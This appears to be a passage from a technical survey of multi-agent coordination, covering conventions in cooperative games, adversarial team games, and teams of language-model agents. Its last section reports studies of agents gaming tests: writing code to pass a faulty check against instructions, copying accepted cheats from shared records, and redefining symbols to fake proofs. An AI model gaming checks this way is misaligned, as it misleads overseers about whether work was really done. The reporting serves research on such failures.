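Removing conventions isn't enough for agents to coordinate if they have no other way to choose between equally good options. In October 2026, Benintendi and colleagues tested this with a game in which two agents get seven steps to deliberate, then each privately pick one of five cards and try to match. Self-play agents succeed every time with their training partner but only 20% of the time, the chance level, with strangers. Other-play agents stay at chance with everyone, because nothing distinguishes one card from another.

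People in this situation might look at a card and watch where their partner looks. Benintendi and colleagues give their agents something similar. Each agent's network produces an *attention map*, which shows how much weight it puts on each part of the image. Their method, MATE, adds two things to other-play. Each agent receives its partner's latest attention map, translated into its own labels, and training rewards the agent for attending to the objects its partner will look at next. If $p_i(e)$ is agent $i$'s attention to object $e$, and $q_j(e)$ is its partner's upcoming attention, with more weight on objects the partner will look at sooner, training reduces

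$$-\sum_e q_j(e)\log p_i(e).$$

MATE agents picked the same card 87% of the time with their training partners and 82% with strangers. Without other-play, the agents went back to private conventions. Removing either the shared maps or the extra training goal left them no better than chance with strangers.

The shared maps are a communication channel, which the self-play and other-play agents didn't have, so much of the improvement in the card game comes from having a channel. But the channel alone wasn't enough, since agents that received the maps without the extra training goal did no better than chance. MATE also needs a program that identifies the relevant objects during training, and Benintendi and colleagues tested it only with AI partners.

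The results were less dramatic in the kitchen game OvercookedV2, where only one agent sees the recipe and the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner carries. With strangers, MATE scored 132.2, the varied-behaviour method 125.3, other-play 116.8 and ordinary self-play 104.2. The varied-behaviour method's score has an error margin of 14.4, so MATE's lead over it could be due to chance.

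### When a convention is worth having

In the kitchen game, self-play agents still did better with their own partners, scoring 167.6 to MATE's 143.3. Whether to rely on conventions therefore depends on how often an agent will meet a partner who shares them. If a fraction $w$ of its partners come from its own training run, self-play is the better choice when

$$w\,(\text{gain with known partners})>(1-w)\,(\text{loss with strangers}).$$

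The published scores give these break-even points:

| Task | Self-play: known partner / stranger | Alternative: known partner / stranger | Self-play is better if $w$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levers (other-play) | 1 / 0.11 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 89% |
| Hanabi with card prediction (other-play) | 24.09 / 17.65 | 24.06 / 22.07 | 99% |
| Kitchen game (MATE) | 167.6 / 104.2 | 143.3 / 132.2 | 54% |

In Hanabi, then, an agent that will ever play with strangers should almost always train with other-play. The choice is closer in the kitchen game because private conventions are worth more. If a team's designer can install the same policies in every member, $w=1$ and the team has no reason to give up its conventions.

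These figures are for strangers from other runs of the same training method, and people can be much harder partners. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two agents, one trained by self-play and one by other-play. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with partners from runs that differed only in random seed. With people it averaged 9.15, even though teams kept their points after losing all their lives, which happened in 85% of its games. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 with people and lost all its lives in 45% of games. It outscored the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks and scored lower on three, but still scored far below its results with other AI agents.

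## Teams that face an opponent

A convention helps partners read each other's actions, but an opponent who knows the convention can read them too. In the card play of bridge, two partners called the defenders play against a third player, the declarer. They can agree on tactics beforehand, but during play they can inform each other only through cards that the declarer also sees. Colluding poker players are in the same position. *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Celli, Bongo and colleagues, 2019) studies such *adversarial team games*, in which the opponent loses whatever the team wins.

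### Why a fixed plan is no longer enough

A team without an opponent never needs to randomise, provided its members can remember everything they have seen. If the team draws a joint policy $\pi$ with probability $x(\pi)$, its expected reward is the average $\sum_\pi x(\pi)V(\pi)$. This can't be higher than the value of the best joint policy in the mix, so the team does at least as well by using that policy every time.

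If there is an opponent who knows the mix, the same mix guarantees the team

$$\min_{\sigma}\sum_{\pi}x(\pi)\,u(\pi,\sigma),$$

where $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the team's expected reward when the opponent uses policy $\sigma$. The opponent has to choose one reply to the whole mix, and a reply that beats one joint policy may do badly against another. A mix can therefore be worth more than any of the joint policies in it.

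In an example from Celli and colleagues, two team members and an opponent each choose left or right without seeing the others' choices, and the team scores only if all three choices match. The team could be two guards protecting a building with two doors, who score 100 if they are both at the door an intruder uses. If both guards go to the same door every time, the intruder uses the other one and they score 0.

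Suppose instead that each guard tosses a separate coin, and that they go left with probabilities $p$ and $q$. They then catch an intruder on the left with probability $pq$ and one on the right with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$. The smaller of these is never above 1/4, so randomizing independently guarantees an average of at most 25. But if the guards toss one coin together beforehand and use the result to choose the same door, they are both at the intruder's door half the time and average 50. This works even if the intruder knows about the coin, as long as the result stays secret.

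A team can also use shared randomness to hide a message from its opponent. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one agent privately sees a bit and publicly announces a bit. Its partner and an opponent then both guess the private bit. The team scores 1 if the partner is right and the opponent is wrong, and −1 otherwise.

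Without shared randomness, the opponent learns everything the partner learns from the announcement, so the team can guarantee only −1/2. If the teammates share a secret coin toss beforehand, the first agent can announce the true bit after heads and the opposite bit after tails. The partner can always decode the announcement, but the opponent can only guess, so the average rises to 0.

### Three levels of communication

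Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, distinguish three kinds of team:

- With **no communication**, each member randomises independently.
- With **communication before play**, the members can draw a joint policy together, then carry out their own parts.
- With **communication during play**, a mediator collects what the members observe and recommends actions to them.

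Each team can imitate the one before it, so the values satisfy $v_{\text{none}}\le v_{\text{before}}\le v_{\text{during}}$. All three values differ if the guards have a lookout who sees which door the intruder picks but can't do anything else. The lookout makes no difference to the first two teams, which still get 25 and 50. If a mediator passes on what the lookout sees, the guards always go to the right door and get 100.

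Celli and Gatti use games like this to show how large the gaps can be. If a game can end in $L$ different ways and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a mediator can multiply the team's value by $L/2$ compared with no communication. Agreeing only before play can multiply it by $L/4$. For example, a game with ten guards and two doors has 2,048 endings. All ten guards reach the right door once in 1,024 attempts if they toss separate coins, but half the time if they share one toss.

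A mediator can also be worth $\sqrt L$ times as much as agreement before play. This happens in a game with one lookout, one guard and many doors, where a shared coin is useless because there is nobody to share it with.

In random games the gaps were much smaller. Celli and Gatti generated three-player games with two actions at each decision and random rewards. For games with 2,048 endings, the mediator could in theory be worth over 45 times as much as agreement before play, but on average it was worth less than twice as much. Team members rarely all need to match the same hidden move when rewards are random, so these averages may understate the gap in games where coordination is essential.

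### The equilibrium for a team that agrees beforehand

The usual solution for the middle case is the *team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device*. The device is anything that draws a joint policy for the team before play, such as the guards' coin. Let $x$ be a probability distribution over joint policies and $y$ one over the opponent's policies. The pair $(x^*,y^*)$ is an equilibrium if, for every $x$ and $y$,

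$$u(x,y^*)\ \le\ u(x^*,y^*)\ \le\ u(x^*,y).$$

The first inequality means the team can't gain even if all its members change their policies together. This is stronger than person-by-person optimality, which only rules out gains from changing one member's policy at a time. The second inequality means the opponent can't gain by changing its own policy.

Without a device, such an equilibrium may not exist. The guards can guarantee only 25 with independent randomness, yet the intruder can't hold them below 50, because two guards who both go left will, half the time, catch an intruder who chooses at random. A shared device closes the gap between these two values.

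Celli and Gatti show that there is always an equilibrium in which the team mixes no more joint policies than the opponent has sequences of moves. This leads to a method called *column generation*. The solver starts with a few joint policies, finds the equilibrium for those, adds the team's best reply to the opponent's current mix, and repeats until no reply improves the result. An opponent with a fixed mix is another source of chance, so finding each best reply is an ordinary cooperative team problem and just as hard.

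Agents can also learn to use a coordination device. Celli and colleagues draw a random signal before each game and show it to every team member but not to the opponent. The signal means nothing at first, but during training the agents learn to associate a joint plan with each value. In their tests, the method came close to the best coordinated play, but it isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

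### Turning a team into one player

Researchers have very good solvers for games between two players with opposite goals, but the standard ones are built on the assumption that a player never forgets. Treating a team as one player breaks this assumption, because that player would have to see the first member's cards when choosing the first member's action and forget them when choosing the second's.

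*Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* (Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) traces this forgetting to three sources. A member may not see a teammate's action, but this is harmless because the joint policy already specifies what the teammate does in each situation. A member may not know who has moved, which dummy moves can fix by giving everyone a known turn. Finally, a member may lack a teammate's private information, which requires a coordinator that, like the one in cooperative teams, sees only what is public to the team.

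Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), in *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games*, give the full conversion:

1. Copy every move by chance or the opponent unchanged.
2. Replace each team member's move with a choice by the coordinator, who picks a prescription that gives an action for each piece of private information the member might have.
3. Carry out the action for the information the member really has. The opponent may see this action, but never the prescription.
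4. Solve the resulting two-player game.

An equilibrium of the converted game provably corresponds to a team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device in the original game. To play this equilibrium, the team draws one of the coordinator's deterministic policies before the game starts, and each member then works out the prescriptions for itself.

Suppose a poker player may hold a jack, queen or king and can bet or fold. The player has two choices for each card, so the coordinator has 2³ = 8 possible prescriptions. One is "bet only with a king". Another is "bet with a king or a jack", where betting with the jack is a bluff.

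If the coordinator picks between these two prescriptions at random and the player bets, the partner and the opponent draw different conclusions. If the three cards are equally likely, the partner is certain that the player has a king under the first prescription and puts the probability at one half under the second. The opponent doesn't know which prescription is in use and puts the probability at two thirds.

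### How large the converted game becomes

As in a cooperative team, the number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the amount of private information. Suppose two members move in turn, and each sees one of three possible cards and chooses between two actions. The coordinator then has 2³ = 8 possible prescriptions for each member, or 8 × 8 = 64 combinations, and a longer game multiplies this number further.

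This growth disappears if all teammates see the same moves by chance and the opponent. The coordinator then has only one situation to cover at each move, so a prescription is a single action and the converted game's size grows only in proportion to the original's. Goofspiel, a bidding card game, has this property, but most poker games don't because players have private cards.

In May 2026, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues published a more compact version. Their coordinator keeps a belief, which here is the set of situations that are still possible. When different sequences of prescriptions lead to the same belief, the choices from there on are identical. The converted game tree repeats those choices for every sequence, while the new *belief graph* stores them once, much as a planner can merge past plans that lead to the same occupancy state. A solver can build the graph directly from the original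 game.

The sizes for three-player Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker, show how much this saves when two players collude against the third:

| Cards in the deck | Original game (nodes) | Converted tree (nodes) | Team's belief graph (links) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 151 | 2,119 | 918 |
| 4 | 601 | 45,049 | 6,711 |
| 6 | 3,001 | 6,768,601 | 336,944 |
| 8 | 8,401 | 617,929,873 | 15,564,765 |

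The graph still grows quickly. Let $b$ be the largest number of actions at any move, $d$ the length of the game and $|H|$ the number of nodes in the original. Let $k$ measure how much the teammates' information differs, by counting the private situations that the team's members might be in when the public information is the same. The converted tree can have up to $b^{2kd+d}$ nodes, while the graph has at most

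$$|H|\,(b+1)^{k+1}$$

links. The length of the game no longer appears in the exponent, but $k$ does. In Texas hold'em with two teams of two, each player may have any of 1,326 pairs of cards, so $k$ can be as high as 2,652. Even if the solver splits every decision into two-way choices, the bound includes a factor of $3^{2652}$, which has over 1,200 digits.

### Which solver is faster

To solve the game on the belief graph, Carminati and colleagues use *counterfactual regret minimisation*. The two sides play each other repeatedly, each shifting towards actions that would have done better so far, and their average play approaches an equilibrium. These are the times to reach an error of 10⁻⁴, including setup, for teams of two against one opponent:

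| Game | Original nodes | $k$ | Belief graph | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | Out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks, 1 bet per round | 98,606 | 10 | 21 s | 28 min |
| Liar's Dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 2 min 31 s | 3 h 19 min |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 43 s | Over 6 h |

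The belief graph is far faster when teammates have little private information, even in games with over a million nodes. Column generation is better for short games with many possible cards, because it never has to list all the prescriptions.

*Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* (2024) uses a different conversion, which branches on the cards a teammate might hold instead of listing prescriptions. It ran 183 to 694 times faster than the 2022 conversion on small poker games. But the claim that it preserves the equilibrium exactly is doubtful, because for two teammates who each move once, the stated growth is only polynomial in the number of cards. A solver could then find the equilibrium efficiently, which would prove P = NP, since Celli and Gatti's hardness result covers teams of two.

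### How hard these games are

A team with a mediator can pool everything it observes, so it really is one player who never forgets, and Celli and Gatti solve its game in polynomial time. For the other teams, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues give the following classification:

| Team's randomness | Against one opponent | Against another team of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | NP-complete | $\Delta_2^P$-complete |
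| Independent | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

$\Delta_2^P$ contains the problems that an algorithm could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to NP questions. $\Sigma_2^P$ contains problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?", where checking one choice against one reply is easy. Both classes are probably harder than NP.

These results look milder than NEXP-completeness for Dec-POMDPs because difficulty here is measured against the size of the whole game tree, which a Dec-POMDP describes in a far shorter form. Planning for a cooperative team on a written-out tree is already NP-hard, and adding a single opponent doesn't move the problem out of NP.

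The 2026 paper also proves a limit on how much the bound for the belief graph can improve. That bound raises the number of actions $b$ to a power that grows with $k$. In general, no solver can achieve the same bound with a fixed number in place of $b$ unless a similarly fast algorithm exists for *k-clique*, the problem of deciding whether a network contains $k$ points that are all linked to each other. The proof turns this problem into a game like the map-colouring one. Two teammates each get a random number from 1 to $k$ and name a point, and they can be certain of scoring only if both have memorised the same $k$ linked points.

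### Two teams that share information late

*Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2021) considers several competing teams, such as rival fleets of automated cars. Each agent sees its own local state and shares it with its teammates $d$ steps later. Everyone sees all the actions and noisy public signals about each team's state. The teams need not have exactly opposite goals.

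Information now comes in three layers: what everyone knows, what one team knows, and what one agent knows. Tang and colleagues turn the game among teams into a game among coordinators, one for each team. Each coordinator sees the first two layers and gives each agent on its team a prescription for acting on the third.

In a cooperative team, everyone knows the prescriptions, so everyone can compute the same public belief. A rival team sees an action but not the prescription behind it, as with the bet in the poker example. It has to infer what the action reveals from the other team's policy, which that team chooses partly to control what rivals infer.

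This affects how much the agents can forget. Tang and colleagues prove that there is always an equilibrium in which each team compresses its private information but keeps the full public history. There may not be one in which the teams also replace the public history with a compressed version based on beliefs. When there is, working backwards from the last step may find it, but the procedure may have no solution at some steps.

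A cooperative team can always rely on the public belief alone, because it contains everything relevant to future rewards. In a game, an agent may also have to set the probabilities of its actions precisely, so that its rivals have no reason to change theirs. Tang and colleagues explain that agents can adjust these probabilities more finely if they use the full history, so a detail that no longer gives any information about the state may still be needed to maintain the equilibrium.

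## Coordinators in teams of language-model agents

Control theorists invented the coordinator to make dynamic programming possible, as Garrido-Merchán notes. Developers often add a real one to teams of language-model agents to divide the work and check the results. A language-model agent is a program in which a model reads text, decides what to do next and uses tools such as a web search or a code editor. The coordinator, called the *lead agent*, splits up the task, gives the parts to worker agents, reads their reports and writes the answer.

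*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) models a team of language-model agents as a Dec-POMDP. Each agent has its own *context*, the text its model can take in at once, and responds to its own observations and the messages it has received. An action is a whole response, made of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. A prescription would have to assign a response to every text a worker might have read, so no lead agent can write out a full prescription.

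| | Theoretical coordinator | Lead agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | No, every agent does its calculations | Yes, as a separate model that uses tokens and makes mistakes |
| What does it see? | Public information only | The task and whatever the workers report |
| What does it send? | An action for every private observation | A task in words |
| What does it believe? | An exact public belief | Whatever its model infers from the text |

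Suppose a lead agent asks a worker to look for signs of a merger in a company's filings, and the worker reports nothing. The worker may have found no signs, missed them or thought them too minor to mention. A coordinator would know which findings lead to silence, because it chose the prescription. A lead agent can also misread the reports it does get. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) scores lead agents on how accurately they use their workers' reports, on 679 tasks in teams with seven workers.

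The idea of public information carries over best. *DICE* (2026) gives the agents a public stream, such as a shared transcript or the lead agent's summary, and private histories, such as notes and retrieved documents. A fixed function sets how much of the agents' actions enters the stream, from nothing to everything, much like the sharing rules above. But a log is public in the theory's sense only if all the agents read it, know that the others do, and keep access to it. If it grows longer than their context windows, they lose the older entries.

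The guarantee of an optimal plan does not apply to these teams, because nobody computes the exact belief or searches all the prescriptions. Even two copies of the same model may produce different conclusions from the same log, since models usually generate words partly at random. Some systems approximate the belief in words. In *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), each agent records its beliefs about the world and its partner in writing, separating personal from public information. It sends a message if it detects a mismatch or a likely conflict, such as two agents about to search the same room.

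### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. *Independent* agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In *peer discussion*, all the agents exchange messages until they agree. The third team has a lead agent, and a hybrid adds some discussion among its workers. Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget. These are the average success rates on five of the sets:

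| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Peer discussion | Lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

In relative terms, the lead agent raised the success rate by 80.8% in financial analysis, while the four kinds of team lowered it by 39% to 70% in planning. Over all six sets, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average.

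The financial questions were easy to divide among workers. One could read the news, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effects on its operations. The Minecraft tasks didn't divide this way. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. In a team, the lead agent assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

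Such messages use up a fixed budget. Each attempt used about 4,800 reasoning tokens on average. A single agent took 7.2 turns, using about 670 tokens per turn, while a team with a lead agent took 27.7 turns, using about 170 per turn.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Their statistical model includes a term for whether extra agents help less when the single agent is strong, but that term is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six sets of tasks. The term that stays significant shows only that teams do well where single agents do well. Some results also don't fit the threshold. Peer discussion helped with office work even though the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and a lead agent lowered the success rate on command-line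 tasks from the single agent's 34% to 28%.

The study's error propagation factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the record of each run. The factor was 17.2 with independent agents, 7.8 with peer discussion and 4.4 with a lead agent, which can catch mistakes before they reach the answer. These factors don't compare numbers of wrong answers. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks on average and single agents on 53%, a ratio of only about 1.2.

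On web research, teams with strong workers and a weak lead agent also did better than teams with a strong lead and weak workers, for all three companies' models. In the theory, by contrast, the coordinator makes all the decisions and the agents just look up their actions.

Teams eventually become inefficient as they grow. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building apps used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Beyond that, each added agent increased the average number of tokens the others used.

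### When every agent has the same facts

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why a team may have little to gain. Let $C$ be everything a single agent can read and $M$ the messages that a team produces from it. If $P_e$ is the lowest achievable probability of a wrong answer, then

$$P_e(C)\ \le\ P_e(M).$$

The single agent, like a fully communicating team, could copy whatever the less informed team does, so it can't do worse if it uses its information well.

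They tested this on questions that require several facts in a row, using four models and five team designs. With 1,000 tokens for thinking, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team design 38.8%. With 10,000, they averaged 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams did better than the single agent with only 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. A team that worked through the question in steps also did better once random words had replaced 70% of the text.

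In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) let methods use as many tokens as they needed and asked whether the gains justified the extra tokens. They compared a single response with repeated self-correction, choosing among three attempts, and debate, on programming, chess and mathematics. They put equal effort into tuning each method's prompts. The largest average gain was 4.6 percentage points, with about two to four times the tokens of a single response. The gains depended heavily on the model and didn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) adds that a method can score higher overall but do worse on particular tasks.

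### When each agent has only some of the facts

Teams have more to offer when no agent has all the information. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a test of 65 such tasks, called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City and East Town have supplies or shelter, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one private fact:

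1. The river is just below the bridge to West City.
2. A dam upstream is about to release water.
3. A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
4. A massive fire blocks the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so North Hill is the right choice. The shared facts alone suggest a different choice, and the agents don't know that their information differs.

Across 15 language models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The best group, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%, 31 points below the same model with all the facts. In the formal models, a group could match the single agent if its members could exchange messages without penalty.

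People have similar trouble. On three of the tasks, human groups got 38.5% right after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review that found the same pattern across many experiments, with groups talking much more about what everyone knows than about what only one member knows.

Li and colleagues then changed how the agents communicated on 18 tasks:

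| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and an objection, then all decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent reveals everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them, so the main difficulty was getting the facts into the discussion. A summariser resembles a lead agent, but it can't include what nobody has mentioned. The sharing rule in the last row makes the team communicate fully. Simply asking agents to share everything worked less well, and in a separate test on three tasks it raised GPT-4.1's groups only to 46.7%.

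GPT-4.1 agents got 51% right in groups of three but only 2% in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder standard by comparing a group with as many independent agents as could run on the same number of tokens. The independent agents count as right if any one of them is. If each had a 10% chance of being right, independently of the others, at least one of four would be right 34% of the time. A perfect judge choosing among their answers couldn't do better, so a group that does must have gained something from its messages.

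When agents forwarded their private facts, their groups beat this standard with models of three sizes, by about a third with the largest model. When all the agents saw the same information, existing methods did not beat even a majority vote at equal cost.

In another experiment, He and colleagues let each agent read one message or pass that allowance to another agent. Some agents collected enough allowances to read everything and became hubs without anyone appointing them. This raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. With a prompt that described this arrangement, the agents could beat the standard with less than half the tokens.

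### A robot that guesses its partner's goal

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, August 2026) used a language model to estimate a partner's private information. A person and a robot took turns building a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each had a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and the finished structure had to match both pictures. The pieces, moves and conversation were public.

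Mangalindan and colleagues write this as a Dec-POMDP but consider the exact coordinator solution impractical, because a prescription would have to cover both moves and speech. Their robot instead keeps a belief $b$ over the person's possible pictures. After the person does or says $e$, the robot updates this belief by Bayes' rule, with an estimated probability in place of a known prescription:

$$b'(g)\ \propto\ q(e\mid g)\,b(g),$$

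where $q(e\mid g)$ is how likely a person with picture $g$ would be to do that. The language model estimates this by predicting moves for each picture and comparing them with the real ones. With four equally likely pictures, a move with probability 0.6 under one and 0.2 under each of the others would raise the belief in the first from 25% to 50%.

The robot's calculation also uses its own picture, which the person can't see. The person therefore can't reproduce the calculation, so the resulting belief isn't public. The robot can only guess how the person chooses moves. A separate program checks that each move is physically possible, so a bad guess can waste a turn but can't make the robot attempt an impossible placement.

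Five people each worked with three versions of the robot:

| Robot | Average steps | People who finished | Trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with belief | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without belief | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Policy learned in self-play | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

The average trust score before the experiment was 68.6. With so few people, the difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The third robot's failure fits the earlier results on conventions. In simulation, two self-play policies finished every time, in five steps on average, but a self-play policy paired with a language model never finished within the 15-step limit.

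### When a shared record spreads cheating

Agents in the formal models can ignore extra information, so it can't lower the value of the best joint policy. Language-model agents, however, may copy the information instead of ignoring it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions told them to report a task they couldn't complete and not to write code just to satisfy a test. Agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

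Working alone, agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Part of this gap may arise because problems that prompt cheating are also more likely to have a cheat in their record. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in some records. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna's rate rose from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. The 44% is high because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which itself prompted some cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

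Lead agents often act as reviewers, but review gave only partial protection against cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Agents took the label as permission, but they also learned from the code how to pass.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

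The habit of cheating could carry over to a new problem within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated.

Messages could also limit cheating if they came early enough. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already labeled it as accepted. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held the share of cheaters to 12% after three rounds.

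The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread among agents writing mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The team soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

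Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents reverse an acceptance. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying of the cheat from 96% to 68%. No one has yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading.
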